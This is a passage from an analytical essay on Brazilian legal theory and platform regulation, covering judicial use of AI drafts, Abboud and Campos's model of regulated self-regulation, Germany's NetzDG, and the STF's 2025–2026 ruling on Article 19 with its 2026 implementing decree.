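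On paper, this is close to what Streck and Abboud's theory would require. The duty to interpret matters more to them than the rule on responsibility. That rule addresses Freitas's objection about power without accountability, since a named judge can be blamed for a bad ruling, but it does not show that the judge thought about the case. A judge can be fully responsible for a ruling after reading the draft for thirty seconds. Audits could reveal such cursory review, for example by comparing the time a judge spends on each draft with its length and difficulty.

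The commission's 2022 draft lists the administration of justice as high risk, so courts would also take on that category's duties. The most useful is the duty to guard against overreliance on automated results, since the main danger is a judge who signs drafts after only skimming them. Litigants could also rely on a statute, not only on the CNJ's administrative rules. The commission drew up the list collectively, so it is not evidence of Abboud's own view of AI in court.

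An AI law could also bind the STF, which Resolution 615 does not do because the CNJ has no power over that court. The STF runs VictorIA and decides which interpretations bind everyone else.

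## Platform regulation and liability for users' posts

Abboud's clearest proposal for regulating technology is regulated self-regulation for social networks. He developed it with Ricardo Campos, who later recommended the model to the Senate's jurists. Brazil now has rules that resemble parts of it. Most of them come from a 2025 Supreme Court ruling on Article 19 and a 2026 presidential decree, because Congress never passed the fake news bill.

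### The book and its authors

*Fake news e regulação* (Abboud, Nery Jr. and Campos, 2021), now in a revised and expanded third edition, collects nineteen chapters on disinformation and the regulation of social networks. According to its imprint, the first edition appeared in 2019 (some references give 2018) and the second in May 2020. Luís Roberto Barroso and Luna van Brussel Barroso write in the preface that nobody owns the truth in an open society, but that deliberate, malicious lies still need to be fought.

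Some of the contributors have worked on Brazilian regulation. Dias Toffoli, an STF justice and a rapporteur in the Article 19 litigation, wrote the opening chapter. Cueva, who chaired the jurists' commission, wrote about alternatives to deleting false news. Several German scholars also contributed, including Martin Eifert on Germany's 2017 network enforcement law and Karl-Heinz Ladeur on "cyber courts" for disputes about posts.

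Abboud wrote only the fourth chapter, with Campos. Campos and Juliano Maranhão wrote another, on the constitutional basis for regulated self-regulation in Brazil, which is evidence of Campos's views but not Abboud's. Under the publisher's notice, each author is responsible for their own ideas, and editing the book does not mean that Abboud agrees with the other eighteen chapters.

### How regulated self-regulation works

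The title of the joint chapter translates as "Regulated self-regulation as a model of proceduralised law". Proceduralised law prescribes how someone must make, review and justify a decision, but mostly leaves the content of the decision open. Regulated self-regulation applies this approach to the rules that companies write for themselves.

If Congress wanted to deal with false health advice online, it could list the claims that networks must delete, but the list would soon be out of date, and Congress would be ruling on medical questions. Or it could require every network to take complaints, answer them within a week and give reasons. The second approach fits Campos's view that the state knows less than the networks. If the networks also had to publish reports, the regulator would learn some of what they know and could adjust the procedure accordingly.

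Germany's network enforcement law, the NetzDG, is the book's main foreign example. It worked roughly like this:

1. A user complained through a form that the network had to make easy to find. The law covered networks with more than two million registered users in Germany.
2. The network checked the post against a list of existing criminal offences. It had 24 hours to remove an obviously illegal post and usually seven days for a less clear one, and it had to give both sides its reasons.
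3. The network could send a hard case to an independent review body recognised by the state, and then had to accept the answer. A 2021 amendment also let users ask the network to reconsider.
4. A network that received more than 100 complaints a year published regular reports on what it had received and removed.
5. The Federal Office of Justice could fine a company up to €50 million for failures such as a defective complaints system. If the fine depended on a post being illegal, a court had to decide that first.

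Most of this law lapsed in 2024, when the EU's Digital Services Act took its place.

The German office supervised the system as a whole and could not choose which posts to delete, as an official would under direct state control of content. Under voluntary self-regulation, a company can drop its own safeguards whenever it likes. In January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, which no law prevented. It could not have dropped its German complaints form in the same way, because the law required one.

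The practical argument for the model is that courts are too slow and too few to handle millions of complaints, while networks already have the staff and software to do it. The model also benefits users, because a company with no legal duties can delete a post without explanation. Under the model, companies must give reasons that the affected person can contest, which is roughly what Abboud asks of judges. In a master's dissertation at IDP, Weck compared the American, German and European approaches and concluded that regulated self-regulation best balances innovation and protection.

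### Objections to the model

The most common worry is that platforms will remove too much. A company that risks a fine for leaving up an illegal post, but risks nothing by deleting a legal one, will delete when in doubt. Supporters can reply that the procedure should protect the author too, with notice, reasons, an appeal and access to a court. In one of the book's chapters, Matthias Kettemann and Anna Sophia Tiedeke ask whether users can sue to have deleted posts restored. The German figures also give the worry only limited support. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under the law and Twitter about 11%, though these figures don't show how many of the removals were mistakes.

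Others object to private companies judging speech at all. The usual answer is that companies already do so under their own terms of service, and that the model adds stated reasons and a review process while courts still make the final decision. I think this answer works for spam or an obvious threat but is much weaker for defamation, which often depends on facts a company cannot find out. The German law nonetheless included insult and defamation.

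The review body may depend on the companies that fund it. Germany required independent, expert reviewers and funding from several networks, and the state could withdraw its recognition of the body. These rules make it harder for a single company to buy favourable decisions, but they do less about interests that all the large networks share. The power to withdraw recognition also gives the government some leverage over a body meant to be independent.

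Enforcement may be weak, because the company applies its own rules and then reports on its own performance. In an undergraduate thesis, Resende (2021) made a similar complaint about the fake news bill that the Senate approved in 2020. Resende accepted that the bill gave users new procedural rights but called its version of regulated self-regulation ineffective. One reply is that the state has to check the reports and punish false ones, as the German office did in 2019 when it fined Facebook €2 million for leaving many complaints out of its count. Oversight can work, but only if the regulator has the staff and legal power to verify the company's numbers.

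### Article 19 before the ruling

Brazil took a different approach in 2014. Under Article 19, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. Massaro and Reis (2025), in *From Shield to Scrutiny*, note that two exceptions already existed, for copyright and for intimate images published without consent. For the images, a notice from the victim was enough, without a court order.

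The rule was meant to prevent censorship. If a complaint alone could make a platform liable, the platform would have good reason to delete whatever anyone complained about. But the rule also meant that people with a justified complaint had to go to court while the post stayed up.

In one of the two cases that reached the STF, a teacher sued over an online community about her, and a court ordered the platform to delete it and pay compensation. The platform appealed, arguing that it owed nothing because it had obeyed the order, according to the STF's case summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*.

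### What the Supreme Court changed

On 26 June 2025, the STF held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did too little to protect fundamental rights and democracy. Thirteen motions for clarification followed. On 17 June 2026, the Court approved the final wording, which Toffoli had compiled in *Proposta consolidada*, and made the decision unappealable that day. TRF6's *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), a federal court bulletin, reproduces the text.

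For most illegal posts, platforms can now become liable after an ordinary notice, where a court order was once required. A platform that leaves the post up shares liability with the author, unless it reviewed the post carefully and can show reasonable doubt about whether it was illegal. Platforms must also act without waiting for a notice against a closed list of serious crimes, including terrorism, incitement to racial discrimination and sexual crimes against children. They are liable under this duty of care only for a systemic failure, meaning they lacked adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. A single post that they miss falls under the ordinary notice rule.

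President Lula's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026) adds administrative duties. It and a companion decree took effect on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm BMA's *Novas regras do Marco Civil da Internet entram em vigor* (2026).

### A defamatory post

Suppose a former patient writes on a social network that a dentist in Recife drills healthy teeth so she can charge for fillings. The dentist says this is false.

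Under the original rule, she could report the post, and the network could delete it or ignore her. If it ignored her, she could sue and ask for an urgent order. The network would owe her damages only if it disobeyed that order, whereas the patient could be liable from the start.

The STF kept the court-order rule for crimes and civil wrongs against a person's honour, while noting that a platform may still remove such a post after an ordinary notice. That seems sensible to me, since a platform cannot verify the facts behind a complaint, and a notice-based rule would give every criticised business or politician an easy way to suppress complaints.

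The decree does require the network to confirm that it received the dentist's notice, tell her what it decided and why, and explain how to contest the decision. Once a court has found the post unlawful, she can also have identical copies removed from every social network by sending a notice, without suing again.

The honour exception and the duty of care can overlap, however, since the STF's list of serious crimes includes the Criminal Code provision that increases the penalty for offending a woman's honour because of her sex. If the patient attacked the dentist's honour because she is a woman, both rules would cover the post. The decree seems to require a court order for a single post like this, though a network that systematically let such posts spread could be liable without one.

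### A fraudulent advertisement

Suppose a fraudster pays the same network to show an advertisement with a fake video of a famous doctor selling a cure for diabetes. A retired man pays R$900 for the cure and receives nothing.

Under Article 19's original rule, the network could accept the fraudster's payment for an advertisement and generally owe the victim nothing unless it had disobeyed a court order about that advertisement. The campaign might end before anyone obtained an order, and the victim could sue the fraudster only if the fraudster could be found.

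Under the ruling, because the advertisement was paid for, the law now presumes that the network was at fault, even if nobody had reported the advertisement. The network can escape liability by proving that it acted diligently and took the advertisement down within a reasonable time. The victim still has to show that the advertisement was illegal and caused his loss.

The 2025 wording presumed liability. In 2026 the STF changed this to a rebuttable presumption of fault. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil*, a law firm briefing, considers the change relevant because it rules out liability without fault. The decree, written four weeks before the change, still presumes "responsibility". The STF's version should prevail in a claim for damages, but lawyers could argue over the mismatch.

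The Court set no deadlines, so much will depend on what counts as a reasonable time. A network that removed the advertisement two hours after it appeared would have a good defence, unlike one that ignored forty complaints over three weeks. The decree also requires networks to take measures against the sale of illegal advertisements and to keep records of each advertisement and its advertiser for a year after the advertisement stops running. Those records could help to identify the fraudster, although the decree lets regulators access them and does not mention victims.

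### How close is this to Abboud and Campos's model?

The ruling requires platforms to adopt self-regulation that covers notices, due process and annual transparency reports. The decree puts the data protection authority (ANPD) in charge of oversight and treats good self-regulation as evidence of good faith. Under the decree, the ANPD cannot tell a platform to moderate an individual post or punish it solely over one decision to keep or remove content. Together, the ruling and decree also provide for complaints and reasoned decisions.

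Neither text includes the independent review body. A user can contest a decision with the platform and then go to court, but no one outside the company has to review hard cases in between. The incentives also favor removal. If a platform removes a post under the duty of care and a court later restores it, the platform owes the author no compensation, whereas leaving the post up could have cost it money. Critics of over-removal fear this situation, and it is where an outside reviewer would be most useful.

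Artigo 19 (2025), a freedom of expression organisation that shares its name with the provision, also criticised the ruling for leaving unclear what counts as a systemic failure. The 2026 wording did not settle this. Baker McKenzie lists several proposals that the Court left out, including detailed requirements for a valid notice and a rule limiting the duty of care to manifestly unlawful content. In July 2026, an organisation called ABLE went to court to suspend the decrees, arguing that the government had not studied their impact and that they could favour large platforms and drive out small ones (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação*). The decree allows but does not require the regulator to set different requirements for small providers. In September, BMA still described both decrees as in force.

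Toffoli's contribution to Abboud and Campos's book is weak evidence that they influenced the duty to self-regulate, and the idea had many other supporters by 2025. There is no known statement by Abboud alone on Article 19, the ruling or the fake news bill, though he may well have made one in a lecture or a legal opinion. The third edition of the book went to press in 2021, before the ruling. Judging from the joint chapter, he might welcome the required procedures and regret the lack of a review body, but this is a guess.

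### Why the fake news bill stalled

Congress could have written these rules itself through the fake news bill. The Senate approved the bill in June 2020 with a provision letting platforms set up a self-regulation body, and the Chamber then rewrote it with heavier duties. Coutinho and Kira (2023), in *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet*, called it an important step and pointed out that, despite its nickname, it went well beyond punishing people who spread or finance disinformation.

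The Chamber voted in April 2023 to treat the bill as urgent. A week later the rapporteur, Orlando Silva, asked to postpone the main vote because he lacked a majority. He had already dropped a proposed supervisory agency to win over opponents, which would have left the law with a serious enforcement problem had it passed. In April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, set the text aside and announced a working group to write a new one.

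The companies had campaigned hard against the bill. The day before the planned vote, Google put a link criticising it on its Brazilian home page. The right's main argument was censorship. Pedroza (2025) found that five members of Congress, including Eduardo and Flávio Bolsonaro, presented digital regulation as state censorship in their speeches. The underlying concern was reasonable, since a government could abuse a power to decide what is false. Regulated self-regulation is meant to avoid giving the government that power, but the distinction is hard to explain in a short speech, and the dispute over the agency made it harder.

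The STF's ruling therefore still fills the gap, but by its own terms only until Congress legislates. The AI bill would not replace the ruling, because senators removed content recommendation from its high-risk list. Maranhão and Melo (2026), in *Qual regulação para as redes digitais?*, argue that decisions by the STF and the electoral court treat the symptom, and that Brazil still lacks a law requiring platforms to be transparent. The Internet Steering Committee, which helps govern the Brazilian internet, called for "general and robust" regulation in early December 2026, with permanent monitoring and enforcement (Jeronymo (2026), in *Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil*). Lula promised to move ahead with platform rules soon after his re-election, according to Diário do Nordeste's *O que está em jogo no avanço das regras para big techs* (2026).
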